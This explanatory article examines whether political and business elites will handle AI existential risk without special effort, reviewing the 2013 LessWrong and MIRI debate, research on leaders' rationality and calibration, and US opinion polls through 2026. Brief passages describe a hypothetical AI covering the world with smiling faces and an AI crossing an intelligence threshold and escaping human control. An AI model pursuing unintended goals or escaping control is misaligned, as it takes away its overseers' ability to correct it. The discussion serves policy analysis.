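# Whether Powerful People Are Likely to Address AI Risk

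## The argument that elites will handle AI risk by default

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes a global catastrophe, including human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. Some people who take this risk seriously expect political leaders, company executives and prominent scientists to see the danger in time and deal with it, because they are capable and well informed and want to stay alive. Others expect them to see it too late or do too little about it. Most of the arguments date from 2013, nine years before the release of ChatGPT. A small group of researchers and forum users set them out in a few posts and one long recorded conversation.

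The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian non-profit that aims to make the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence go well. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) starts from the leading AI companies' stated goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI general enough to do anything a human can do. The worry is that such a system might pursue something its makers did not intend. The MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an example in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). Programmers watch an AI make people happy ten thousand times, always by making them smile. The AI then becomes powerful enough to manufacture smiling faces directly, and it covers the world with them. Its goal never changed, but the programmers had mistaken it for a different one because they had only seen the AI act in situations where both goals led to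 the same behaviour. Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, both then at Stanford, found this kind of failure implausible, according to MIRI's summary of the meeting (2014). Because the size of AI risk is disputed, the question about elites is whether they would act on the risk if it is real.

In this debate, elites are people whose decisions shape governments, large companies, scientific fields or the use of great fortunes. They include presidents, chief executives, billionaires and Nobel laureates. These groups know different things and answer to different people, but participants in the debate often switched from discussing one to another without saying so. The default response is what elites would do about AI risk without special effort by people already worried about it.

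Calling elites rational can mean that they are good at choosing actions that achieve their own goals (instrumental rationality) or at forming beliefs that match the evidence (epistemic rationality). A politician who keeps winning elections is highly rational in the instrumental sense but may still hold false beliefs about economics, some of which may even help with voters. Being aware of a danger means only having heard of it, so a minister can be aware of AI risk without believing in it, making it a high priority or acting on it.

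### Muehlhauser's question and the argument for hope

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, asked readers of the web forum LessWrong whether the world's elite decision-makers would handle the creation of human-level AI "just fine" without the special efforts that Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought necessary. His post, *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?*, first gave reasons for concern. He wrote that otherwise intelligent people said unreasonable things about AI safety, and that many people who had believed AI was around the corner had not taken safety very seriously. He added that elites had mishandled the Iraq War, climate change and the 2008 financial crisis, and that AI might arrive rather suddenly.

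He then set out an argument for hope, which he did not endorse. He credited its basic structure to the researcher Carl Shulman, who did not necessarily endorse the details either. The argument is that visible signals will probably come before advanced AI, that elites will probably take safety measures if such signals come, and that the creation of AI will go fine if elites take those measures.

Muehlhauser expected signals because new ideas in AI often need years of small adjustments, performance in vision, speech and games had mostly improved along smooth curves, and people's expectations shift as tests show AI reaching human level at one task after another. Observers could also chart an AI's growing ability to improve its own design. His evidence that elites respond to signals was their effective action on asteroids, the large resources going into climate change and the growing availability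 of information. He added that leaders have selfish reasons, both personal and tribal, to reduce AI risk that they may lack in the case of climate change. He gave thinner support for the claim that their measures would be good enough. He argued that leaders can find the best experts through simple rules of thumb such as Nobel prizes, that the easiest AI to build may be one whose makers can adjust its tendency to act, that early AIs could help solve the safety problems of later ones, and that arms races are not insurmountable.

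Muehlhauser conceded that the argument, as stated, was not deductively valid. A chain of likely steps need not have a likely end. The probability of a good outcome by this route is

P(signals) × P(measures, given signals) × P(measures suffice, given both).

With illustrative values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, the product is about 0.58. The probability that the creation of AI goes well would be at least that high, since it might also go well for other reasons, such as the technical problem turning out to be easy.

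He had doubts about each factor. He saw a more than 10 percent chance that no visible signals would precede AI, thought that elites often fail to act effectively despite plenty of warning, and expected their safety measures to fall short. In a second post of 15 June 2013, *Elites and AI* (2013), he said his answer at the time was "probably not".

Several people's outlook on AI risk depends on whether they expect clear warning signals. In Open Philanthropy's transcript, Yudkowsky said he would be much more optimistic about civilisation if he expected AI disasters of gradually increasing size, which people could chart. He did not expect this, because he thought an AI able to improve itself would leap ahead too fast. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expected gradual progress and was hopeful as a result. In *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists* (2020),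 Shah summarised interviews with four researchers, himself among them, who expected others to solve AI safety "by default". He gave a roughly 90 percent chance that AI would cause no existential catastrophe even if longtermists, people who give great weight to the far future, did nothing further. If AI capability jumped suddenly, he put the chance of doom at 70 percent, with far less confidence in the number. Shah also said his optimism depended on machine-learning researchers properly solving the problems they saw, rather than applying patches that fail on stronger systems.

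### Sinick's premises and predictions

Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, replied to Muehlhauser with a bolder claim than Shulman's argument required. He expected elites to handle AI risk about as well as ordinary human limitations allow. His reply, much of which Muehlhauser reprinted in *Elites and AI*, rests on these premises:

1. The people with the most power tend to be the most rational, and this tendency will grow stronger over time, barring disruptions such as economic collapse.
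2. The most rational people are the likeliest to be aware of AI risk and to work to avert it.
3. Information about the danger keeps growing. The danger had little prominence at the Dartmouth conference of 1956, where AI began as a field. It had more by 2013 and would have more still later.
4. The amount of checking for risks, relative to the amount of skilled work that people do, will rise. People enjoy important problems, and risk checking is more important than most of what they would otherwise be doing.
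5. Humanity has averted bad outcomes better than one might have guessed. More than 10,000 nuclear weapons exist, and states have used only two in war.
6. AI risk threatens people alive today as well as future generations, so even people indifferent to the far future have a motive to prevent it.

The argument depends most on the claim about power, because that claim extends it from clever people to presidents and chief executives. Sinick reasoned that as markets become more efficient, chance plays a smaller part in who succeeds. He thought that wealth was moving towards more rational people and that wealth brings political bargaining power. He also thought that the most powerful countries broadly had the most rational leaders, by which he meant leaders able to run a country. He considered the claim much less true of 1950 than of 2013 and expected it to be much truer by 2050.

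Other participants objected that worldly success is at most evidence of instrumental rationality. If "rational" means "whatever wins", then the powerful are rational by definition, and nothing follows about how they would judge an unfamiliar technology. Sinick agreed that his claim was not obvious. He had admitted from the start that he was blurring the skills of pursuing near-term goals and pursuing distant ones, because they overlap a fair amount. He cited China, which was investing heavily in nuclear and renewable energy years before it would need them. But Chinese planners already believed in the danger they were addressing, so the example is little evidence of whether leaders would come to believe in AI risk.

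His only example of risk checking came from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Its physicists had asked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and, to his knowledge, dismissed the idea without much double-checking. Another participant suspected that risk checking had instead become worse since then, because scientists now worry more about funding for their fields. That participant contrasted the Los Alamos report on atmospheric ignition, which curious people had written, with a later safety review of a particle collider that looked like public relations. Neither had enough cases to establish a trend.

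One objection to the survival motive was that warnings of a global catastrophe will not move anyone who thinks they can just unplug the AI. Sinick answered that the arguments for AI risk are not difficult, or at least no more difficult than those for man-made global warming, and that thirty years of public discussion would make them accessible to policy-makers. He thought misaligned incentives had held back climate policy far more than the difficulty of the arguments had.

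While defending these premises, he predicted that concern about AI safety would spread through the scientific community "before long" and reach political leaders through their policy advisers, who listen to scientists. He granted that AI safety needs a substantial shift in perspective, but predicted that it would happen organically, well before the creation of AI was imminent. He also thought it might be enough for 10 percent or fewer of the people working on AI to work on safety. Some would choose safety because it is easier to stand out in a small field, and political leaders, if they were as rational as he expected, would give such people grants and prestige.

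### What depends on the answer

Sinick argued that elites would respond near-optimally to AI risk, but he said explicitly that this does not mean the risk is low. In his example, people correctly recognise that building an AI would cause extinction with 99 percent probability and respond very well by adopting policies to prevent it, but the policies fail at some point in the next 10,000 years and everyone dies.

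A person deciding whether to work on AI risk needs to know how much their work would reduce the probability of catastrophe, compared with the default response. Sinick concluded that if elites already do the best anyone could hope for, extra effort would change little. This holds even if catastrophe is likely.

His conclusion follows only if the response is near-optimal, not just fairly good. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was another of the four people whose interviews with the research group AI Impacts Shah summarised. He estimated that AI risk lowers the expected value of the future by roughly 10 percent, which made him an optimist by the field's standards. According to Shah's summary, he also thought that concerted effort by longtermists could cut the loss to 5 percent, and he valued such work highly for that reason.

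Organisations have based their plans on whether they expect elites to handle AI risk. Yudkowsky told the October 2013 meeting that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem on its own, so MIRI's mission was to do it. In its *Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), MIRI thought it very unlikely that technical research would advance quickly enough to prevent extinction. Its new objective, according to its *Communications Strategy* (2024), is to convince major powers to shut down the development of the most capable AI systems worldwide. Unlike MIRI's 2013 plan, which did not rely on elites, this one cannot succeed unless heads of government act.

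In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), Matthew Barnett gave reasons for optimism similar to Sinick's: people think ahead and often take expert advice, AI capabilities will grow noticeably over years, and people naturally care about not being killed. But he drew a different practical conclusion. Because he expected substantial regulation by default, he urged people worried about AI risk to focus on making the rules well designed. He estimated a 60 to 90 percent chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt AI safety regulations with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. He still thought specialists could usefully work on problems that society might neglect, such as a slow drift in the values of future AIs.

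### Incentives, timing and comprehension

For *Elites and AI*, Muehlhauser and two interns collected opinions they happened to find. He warned that the sample did not represent any particular group, so its value lies in the reasons people gave. The Stanford philosopher Ken Taylor thought people were unlikely to handle superhuman AI well because it would emerge where "we make a mess out of everything", much as nuclear technology had emerged in wartime, when the chance of using it well was low. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, was also somewhat pessimistic. He feared that people who wait until the last moment to do the right thing might lose the chance to do it, but he took hope from the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons.

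Anna Salamon, then a MIRI researcher, disagreed with Taylor for two reasons. She said AI was probably not close, so people would have thought about it more by the time it came. She also argued that nobody profits from an AI that escapes human control and kills everyone, whereas somebody would have profited if Germany had built the atomic bomb first and taken over the world. Her second point is among the best reasons to expect elites to act, though the economist James Miller feared that rival nations might race to build superhuman AI even if they knew that haste could destroy the world.

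Christiano described how incentives could keep up with the problem of controlling AI. As long as control methods are not quite satisfactory, he argued, the rewards for improving them are comparable to those for making AI more capable, and where the methods are particularly poor, the incentive to fix them is very strong. Developers would also get practice, because each control problem would follow a slightly easier one with slightly smaller consequences for failure. He expected it to become fairly clear, perhaps years ahead, that AI able to compete broadly with humans was coming, and he expected governments and researchers to turn to safety as this became clear. He also described ways these expectations could prove wrong.

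The cryptographer Wei Dai started from similar assumptions but reached a different conclusion. He thought that even with steady progress in AI capability and apparent progress in control, it was probably only a matter of time until some AI crossed a threshold of intelligence and escaped. Mainstream elites might then scramble to slow AI down and find control methods that scale, but most likely too late to make a difference. A commenter on Muehlhauser's first post suggested that reward and punishment, trade and law might all work on an AI of roughly human intelligence but fail on a far more intelligent one, and that their early success would make elites complacent. The incentives Christiano describes push companies and governments to fix faults they can see, so they would not prompt anyone to fix a decisive fault that stays hidden until the AI is too capable to stop.

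At the October meeting, the dispute moved to whether powerful people could understand the problem at all. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of GiveWell, said it is not that hard to get powerful people to back a call for care once somebody explains that a technology could have national security implications. Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, pointed out that NASA takes seriously the dangers of asteroids and of chain-reaction collisions among space debris. He also believed that DARPA, the US military's research agency, had once declined to fund synthetic biology over safety concerns. According to MIRI's summary, both men thought it was relatively easy to rally people behind safety, while Yudkowsky thought it was hard.

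Yudkowsky's reason was that those dangers are easier to grasp. He ranked them from easiest to hardest: asteroids, global warming, engineered viruses, nanotechnology and AI. He thought governments could understand the dangers up to engineered viruses, but not nanotechnology or AI. Sinick had rated AI risk about as difficult as global warming. If Sinick is right, the outcome depends mostly on leaders' incentives. If Yudkowsky is right, good incentives are not enough, because leaders would not know how to act on them. Sinick later studied past cases for MIRI, and MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) includes some that he counted as evidence against his own optimism.

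Sinick's conclusion depends on five conditions. Powerful people must judge unfamiliar dangers well, not just manage their own careers well. They must become aware of AI risk early enough to matter. Capable people and large sums of money must go into safety work, meaning research or policy work that reduces AI risk rather than making AI more capable. Each leader, company and country must face incentives that let those who see the danger act on it. And they must take measures equal to the problem. A near-optimal response requires all five conditions to hold strongly, but it can still be reasonable to expect elites to do something useful if several hold only weakly.

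## Are powerful people more rational than others?

Sinick's optimism depends heavily on the premise that power tends to go to the most rational people. Nobody appears to have tested a large group of presidents, billionaires or Nobel laureates for rationality, so the evidence is indirect. Economists have compared the careers of Swedish, Finnish and Norwegian men with their scores on tests they took as conscripts. These tests measured ability, which helps people reason well but does not guarantee that they will. Political scientists have given politicians and ordinary citizens the same problems, and have checked experts' predictions against what later happened. These studies came closer to measuring judgement, though not about a danger like AI.

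### Ability at the top

Sweden has unusually good data on chief executives because military service was compulsory there and the army tested almost every man at 18. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, matched the test results of 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978 to company records for 2004 to 2010. About 26,000 of the men had run a company in those years. The army measured cognitive ability with written tests of reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. A psychologist also interviewed each conscript and scored him on what economists call noncognitive ability, which includes qualities such as emotional stability, persistence, initiative and willingness to take responsibility.

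The median chief executive of a large company (at least 10 billion kronor, or about $1.3 billion, in assets) scored higher than 83 percent of men in cognitive ability and 92 percent in noncognitive ability, and was taller than 74 percent. Fewer than one in five of these executives were in the top 5 percent for cognitive ability, and on average they scored slightly below doctors, lawyers and engineers. Adams and colleagues estimated that noncognitive ability made up 58 percent of the three traits' combined weight in becoming a chief executive, cognitive ability 31 percent and height 12 percent. They also estimated that one extra centimetre of height helped a man about as much as 0.9 extra IQ points.

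More than 60,000 men who never reached the top had a better combination of the three traits than the median large-company chief executive. About 18,000 men with such scores worked in management, over a hundred times the number of large-company chief executives, so a lack of interest in business cannot explain why they rose no further. The three traits also accounted for only about a tenth of the extra pay that large-company chief executives received. Adams and colleagues concluded that the traits may be necessary for reaching the top but are not sufficient, and that the skills a chief executive needs are hard to measure. Boards may therefore be selecting for good judgement in ways that an army test at 18 would miss, but they may also be selecting for connections or luck.

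Swedish politicians are also abler than average. In their 2017 paper *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan, Olle Folke and colleagues used the conscription scores to show that municipal politicians and members of parliament were on average smarter and better leaders than the people they represented. The difference remained when they compared politicians with people from the same family background, so privilege alone does not explain it.

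Economists and sociologists disagree about whether ability keeps rising with income, even among the highest earners. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, studied 59,000 Swedish men. Cognitive ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above average, equivalent to an IQ of 115 or outscoring about 84 percent of people. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. In its announcement of the study, the University of Amsterdam (2023) cautioned that the results covered only Swedish men and only cognitive skills.

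Finnish and Norwegian men do not show the same plateau. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, applied a similar method to Finnish conscripts. His results closely matched the Swedish ones for the lower 90 percent of earners, but above that, average ability rose more steeply instead of flattening. Terviö could not explain the difference. With Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg, he then studied more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. According to their abstract, reprinted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution in *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), the top 1 percent of earners scored about one standard deviation higher than median earners, and almost none of them had very low scores.

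The studies disagree about how intelligence changes with earnings near the top, but they roughly agree that men in the top 1 percent of earnings are about one standard deviation more intelligent than the average or median man. About one man in six scores at least that high. None of the studies can separate the very rich from the well paid. The Finnish records, for example, replace each wage in the top 1 percent with the median wage of that group, so a surgeon and a billionaire could appear to earn the same.

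### How much selection can achieve

If power and rationality are related, but only loosely, how much more rational should powerful people be? Suppose that both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that the correlation between them is r. A correlation of 0 means that knowing a person's power is no help in predicting their rationality, and a correlation of 1 means that it predicts their rationality perfectly. Someone who is P standard deviations above average in power will then be, on average, r × P standard deviations above average in rationality. The top 1 percent in power are on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so

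average rationality of the top 1 percent = r × 2.67.

With r = 0.3, the powerful group's average rationality would be 0.8 standard deviations above the population's. The group's average member would be more rational than about 79 percent of the population, and roughly three in ten members would be in the population's most rational tenth.

Sinick needs powerful people to judge an unfamiliar danger well, which is a narrower skill than general rationality. Suppose that this skill correlates with rationality at s, and that power adds nothing further once rationality is taken into account. The average advantage then shrinks to

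r × s × 2.67.

If s is also 0.3, the average powerful person would be 0.24 standard deviations above the population mean at judging unfamiliar dangers, ahead of only about 59 percent of people. About 15 percent of powerful people would be in the population's best tenth, so a cabinet of twenty ministers would have about three such people, compared with two among twenty people chosen at random.

| Correlation of power with rationality (r) | Rationality of the top 1 percent in power | Skill at judging an unfamiliar danger, if s = 0.3 | Skill at judging an unfamiliar danger, if s = 0.6 |
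|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

*The last three columns give averages in standard deviations above the population mean.*

Heads of government and founders of giant companies are much rarer than one person in a hundred, but stricter selection helps only modestly. The most powerful one in a million people would average 4.95 standard deviations above the mean in power. With both correlations at 0.3, their expected advantage in judging an unfamiliar danger would still be only about 0.45 standard deviations.

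The Nordic data give some support for setting r near 0.3, if intelligence stands in for rationality and earnings for power. A one-standard-deviation advantage in intelligence among the top 1 percent of earners implies a correlation of about 0.37. But s is a guess, because nobody has measured how well rationality predicts skill at judging unfamiliar dangers. If s were 0.6 instead of 0.3, powerful people's estimated advantage in judging such dangers would double.

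The assumption that holding power has no further effect on rationality could be wrong in either direction. Powerful people have staff, confidential briefings and access to the best experts, which should improve their judgement. But a career spent competing for power may favour confident people over careful ones, and subordinates may hesitate to contradict a leader. Experiments on people who already hold office are useful because they capture some of these effects as well as the effects of selection.

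### Politicians' choices

*Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) compared serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel with people outside politics on decision problems that psychologists use to reveal common errors. Between 155 and 382 politicians completed each main task.

One task concerned sunk costs, meaning money already spent that cannot be recovered. A sensible decision about whether to continue a programme depends only on its future costs and benefits, but people often continue a failing programme because they have already spent so much on it. Politicians made this error more often than other people. *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies*, the researchers' article for Good Authority, reports that politicians agreed to extend such programmes far more often than citizens did, and that larger sunk costs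 did not deter them.

Politicians were also more likely to favour a policy when the question presented it as the status quo. Another task tested framing, the effect of describing the same outcomes in different words. In the standard version, a disease threatens 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that will certainly save 200 of them to one with a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the same options are worded in terms of deaths instead of lives saved, most people prefer the gamble. Framing strongly affected politicians too.

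These results are for ordinary legislators, and a head of government with a large staff might do better. They are still evidence against Sinick's view, because elections are one of the main ways people compete for power, and the winners in three countries were not generally better at avoiding these errors. Attachment to sunk costs and to the status quo would also make it harder for a government to stop a large AI programme it had committed to.

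Other experiments have found smaller differences between politicians and the public. The Harvard political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected experiments run on both ordinary people and political elites (current or former politicians, civil servants and military officers). Each experiment randomly varied some detail of a situation and measured how far people's answers shifted. Kertzer made 162 comparisons and found a statistically significant difference between elites and the public in only 19, after correcting for the false positives that so many tests would produce. Guntermann and Lenz (2022) checked his analysis in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*. When they dropped unsuitable comparisons and combined similar ones, the share with a significant difference rose from 12 to 23 percent.

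They also found a weakness in the underlying experiments. Of the 139 comparisons they considered suitable, only 28 showed a significant effect on the public and only 30 on elites. If an experiment influences nobody, the two groups will look alike even if they think differently. Elites and the public differed in 43 percent of the comparisons that showed an effect on the public, and in 63 percent of those that showed an effect on elites. Those percentages come from few cases, and selecting experiments with detectable effects probably exaggerates them. Kertzer's finding is therefore weaker evidence of similarity than it first appears, and Kertzer did not test which group reasons better.

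Kertzer also compared the opinions of American foreign policy leaders with those of the public, using surveys from 1975 to 2018. Much of the difference disappeared once he adjusted for characteristics such as age and education. Adjustment raised the lowest yearly correlation between the two groups' opinions from 0.38 to at least 0.76. Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020) interpreted this as showing that elites argue from their class and demographic biases, not from their expertise. That claim goes beyond the data, because people gain expertise partly through education. But the result is evidence against the idea that leaders' opinions reflect special insight that comes with power.

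### Overconfidence

A leader deciding what to do about AI risk has to judge how likely a catastrophe is and how far to trust that judgement. Calibration is how closely people's stated confidence matches how often they are right. If a well-calibrated official gives each of 100 statements a 90 percent chance of being true, about 90 of them will be true.

In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman tested about 2,000 national security officials from NATO countries and their partners. When these officials put the chance that a statement was true at 90 percent, it was true less than 60 percent of the time. A very short training exercise reduced this overconfidence. Their careers had not corrected it, even though they had reached responsible positions in a profession that depends on judging uncertain threats.

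Experts who advise on policy have a similar problem. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected roughly 28,000 predictions over two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. The experts' predictions were little more accurate than those of well-informed amateurs and less accurate than simple statistical rules that assumed past trends would continue. About 15 percent of the events they had called impossible or nearly impossible happened. Experts who drew on many different ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big theory, and the more famous experts tended to be more overconfident.

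Sinick expected concern about AI to reach political leaders through their advisers. Tetlock's finding about fame is a problem for this argument, because if leaders notice the most prominent experts first, they may hear from some of the worst calibrated. Tetlock asked about ordinary political and economic events, such as elections and changes in growth, so the 15 percent figure is not an estimate of AI risk. It is a reason to give little weight to an expert's assurance that something cannot happen. Overconfidence can also lead people to exaggerate a danger, so an expert who is certain of catastrophe deserves the same suspicion.

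Knowing more about a subject does not always improve people's judgment. *How to Represent*, a thesis on how politicians respond to voters, includes an experiment in which Swedish representatives with more expertise in a policy area were worse at voicing the public's preferences in that area. It suggests that expertise makes them overconfident, so they dismiss opinions they disagree with. Ignoring voters can be right when they are mistaken, but dismissing disagreement would be more dangerous in an AI specialist who runs a company and has to weigh a warning from outside it.

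### Leaders' response to evidence

Leaders with poor initial judgement could still handle AI risk well if they changed their minds when they saw good evidence. The most encouraging study is *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), for which Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira, Gautam Rao and a colleague ran experiments in 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and they revised their beliefs after seeing them. They also rightly valued larger studies more than smaller ones.

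In a second experiment, the researchers told some mayors about evidence that sending taxpayers reminder letters increases the tax they pay. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the policy. The result matters because the researchers observed what governments did, not only what leaders said they believed. But reminder letters are cheap, they bring in money, and other governments had already tried them and measured the effect. No similar trial can establish how likely AI is to cause a global catastrophe, and acting on that risk could cost far more than sending letters.

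Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville studied how policymakers at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops changed their beliefs about development programmes. The policymakers revised their beliefs more after good news about a programme than after bad news. They also paid too little attention to how uncertain each result was. This second finding is in some tension with the Brazilian mayors' preference for larger studies, although a person can prefer a large study and still misread its margin of error. If the preference for good news carries over to AI, leaders will accept evidence that AI is useful more quickly than evidence that it is dangerous.

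The two studies give Sinick some support, since both found leaders and officials who learn from evidence. But they learned about policies with measurable results, and nobody has shown that they would learn as well about a disaster that has never happened.

### Which kind of rationality power rewards

In the 2013 discussion, Sinick defended his premise with a slogan popular on LessWrong, "rationality is systematized winning." One participant replied that the slogan could apply at most to instrumental rationality. Another said that holding power shows only that a person is good at building a reputation in a particular field. This participant added that most powerful people are not computer scientists, and that most computer scientists at the time did not care about AI risk either. The participant asked why a president would pick it out from all the other things to worry about.

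Sinick had assumed from the start that skill in pursuing near-term goals overlaps with skill in pursuing distant ones. This is partly right. Success also requires some epistemic rationality when false beliefs quickly harm the person who holds them, as when a chief executive loses money by misjudging customers or a general loses battles by misjudging the enemy. Intelligence also helps with both kinds of rationality, and the Nordic data show that successful people are more intelligent than average.

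The overlap between power and good judgment should be much smaller for rare and distant dangers than for matters where people get regular feedback. A chief executive can have a long and profitable career before finding out whether they were right to dismiss AI risk or to take it seriously. Without that feedback, markets and elections cannot reward the better judge. Even people with strong reasons to get something right can keep getting it wrong, as many bankers did about house prices before 2008.

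Public opinion is a good test of whether practical incentives lead to accurate beliefs, because people who make foreign policy have practical reasons to know what voters want and can look it up in a poll. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2026) compared surveys of 4,852 foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the American public between 2004 and 2024. The elites consistently believed that the public was more isolationist than it was. This suggests that practical incentives alone do not guarantee accurate beliefs, even about something pollsters measure regularly.

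Another participant in the 2013 discussion argued that, among people who badly want power, the most rational tend to get more of it, but also thought that very rational people are rare and less likely than others to want more power than they already have. Sinick agreed, which weakens the premise considerably. If very rational people tend not to compete for power, even a process that reliably selects the most rational competitors will often miss them.

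Intelligence does seem to help people gain power, and Sinick could fall back on this, but intelligence offers little protection against some kinds of biased reasoning. One example is myside bias, the tendency to evaluate evidence in a way that favours what one already believes. A 2013 review by Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak found that the strength of this bias has very little relation to intelligence. Highly intelligent people are better at finding arguments, but they can use that skill to defend an opinion as easily as to test it.

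Dan Kahan and colleagues went further and argued that skill with numbers can make political bias worse. They showed about 1,100 Americans a table of results that was easy to misread, telling some that it came from a skin cream trial and others that it showed the effect of gun control on crime. Numerate people did better on the skin cream problem. On gun control, their advantage appeared mainly when the right answer suited their politics, so liberals and conservatives with strong numerical skills disagreed more than those with weak ones. In later replications, researchers have often found that politics distorts how people read the numbers, but less often that the distortion is worse among the numerate. It is safer to conclude, as Stanovich's review did, that intelligence does not reliably remove the bias.

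*Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Davies and Roy-Stang, 2025) applies research of this kind to AI. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can recall examples, and nobody can recall an event that caused human extinction, so Davies and Roy-Stang expect people to underestimate such dangers. They also suggest that AI developers may concentrate on a product's obvious harms and set safety goals too narrow to cover unprecedented ones. These are mostly predictions from general research on bias, and Davies and Roy-Stang propose experiments to test whether they hold for AI. They point out that relying on easily recalled examples can also lead people to exaggerate the danger, for instance just after watching a film about killer robots.

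### Whether the link is growing stronger

None of the studies described here tests Sinick's further claim that the link between power and rationality grows stronger over time, as markets become more efficient and leave less to chance. Adams and colleagues observed Swedish chief executives over only seven years. The Finnish and Norwegian researchers described how ability varies with income, but not whether that relationship has strengthened since the mid-twentieth century.

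Some of the Swedish results do fit the mechanism Sinick had in mind. Chief executives of non-family companies had cognitive ability about half a standard deviation higher than founders or heirs running family companies. Adams and colleagues suggest that families may settle for less able leaders because they choose from a small pool, although they add that connections and early business experience may make up for the difference. If open competition has been replacing inheritance, the average ability of chief executives may have risen. But these results compare companies in the same period, so they cannot show that such a change took place. They also concern ability, so they leave open whether competition has improved anyone's judgement of unfamiliar dangers.

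Research on changes in the wider labour market does not provide the missing evidence. Izadi and Tuhkuri (2024), in *Evolving Returns to Personality*, found that employers have come to reward extraversion more. The change was greatest among lower earners and people on the edge of employment, so it reveals little about who reaches the top, and extraversion is in any case a different trait from rationality. To test Sinick's claim, researchers would need to give the same test of judgement to holders of the same offices several decades apart. Tetlock and Friedman asked different questions of different kinds of people, so their results cannot be used to make this comparison.

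## Does awareness of AI risk rise over time?

Leaders whose judgement is only a little better than other people's could still respond well to AI risk if warnings accumulated until they were hard to miss. Sinick expected this, and predicted that concern would spread from scientists to political leaders well before human-level AI was imminent. Pollsters have since asked the American public several questions about AI year after year. The evidence on scientists, executives and politicians is patchier and comes mostly from their public statements.

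### Hearing, believing, ranking and voting

Headlines about polls tend to conflate hearing about AI risk, believing in it, ranking it above other issues, and voting based on it. Elected leaders have the most reason to respond to an issue's salience, meaning how much attention people give it and how much it affects their votes at a given time.

Almost all Americans have now heard of AI, and many use it. In June 2025, 95 percent had heard at least a little about AI, according to a Pew Research Center survey summarised by the website jc-aiwiki. Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 49 percent of adults used chatbots in February 2026, compared with 33 percent in 2024, although the earlier survey worded the question differently. The share of Americans who call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 70 percent in 2026, according to Gallup's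 *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). These surveys asked about AI in general, so they don't measure how many people had heard that it might cause human extinction. That awareness is hard to measure because asking people about extinction also tells them about the idea.

Fewer people believe in AI risk than have heard of it, and few make AI a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, discussed a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of respondents thought extinction likely and still left AI out of their top two. About one in fourteen of those who expected extinction ranked AI that high, compared with about one in eighteen of the other respondents.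 These fractions come from rounded percentages, but they suggest that expecting extinction had little effect on whether a voter made AI a priority.

People who do not rank AI among their main concerns are unlikely to choose a candidate because of it. Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, but a party can win for many reasons, so the result is weak evidence that people voted on AI risk. Jain compared AI with abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court did it. In the same discussion, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make AI a prominent issue. If he is right, voters will put little pressure on politicians to prevent a first disaster, no matter how many voters expect one.

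### The public since 2021

Pollsters have rarely asked the same question about AI for long enough to reveal a trend, as Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out. One of the longest series comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which has asked since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 percent in December 2022, two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, to 52 percent in early August 2023, and was still 52 percent in June 2026. Pew changed the question's wording after the first survey in 2021, but the 2022 and 2023 surveys used the same wording.

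The overall share of U.S. adults who are more concerned than excited about AI has been level since 2023, but it has moved in opposite directions in different age groups. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 55 percent in 2026 among adults under 30, and fell from 59 to 47 percent among people aged 50 to 64.

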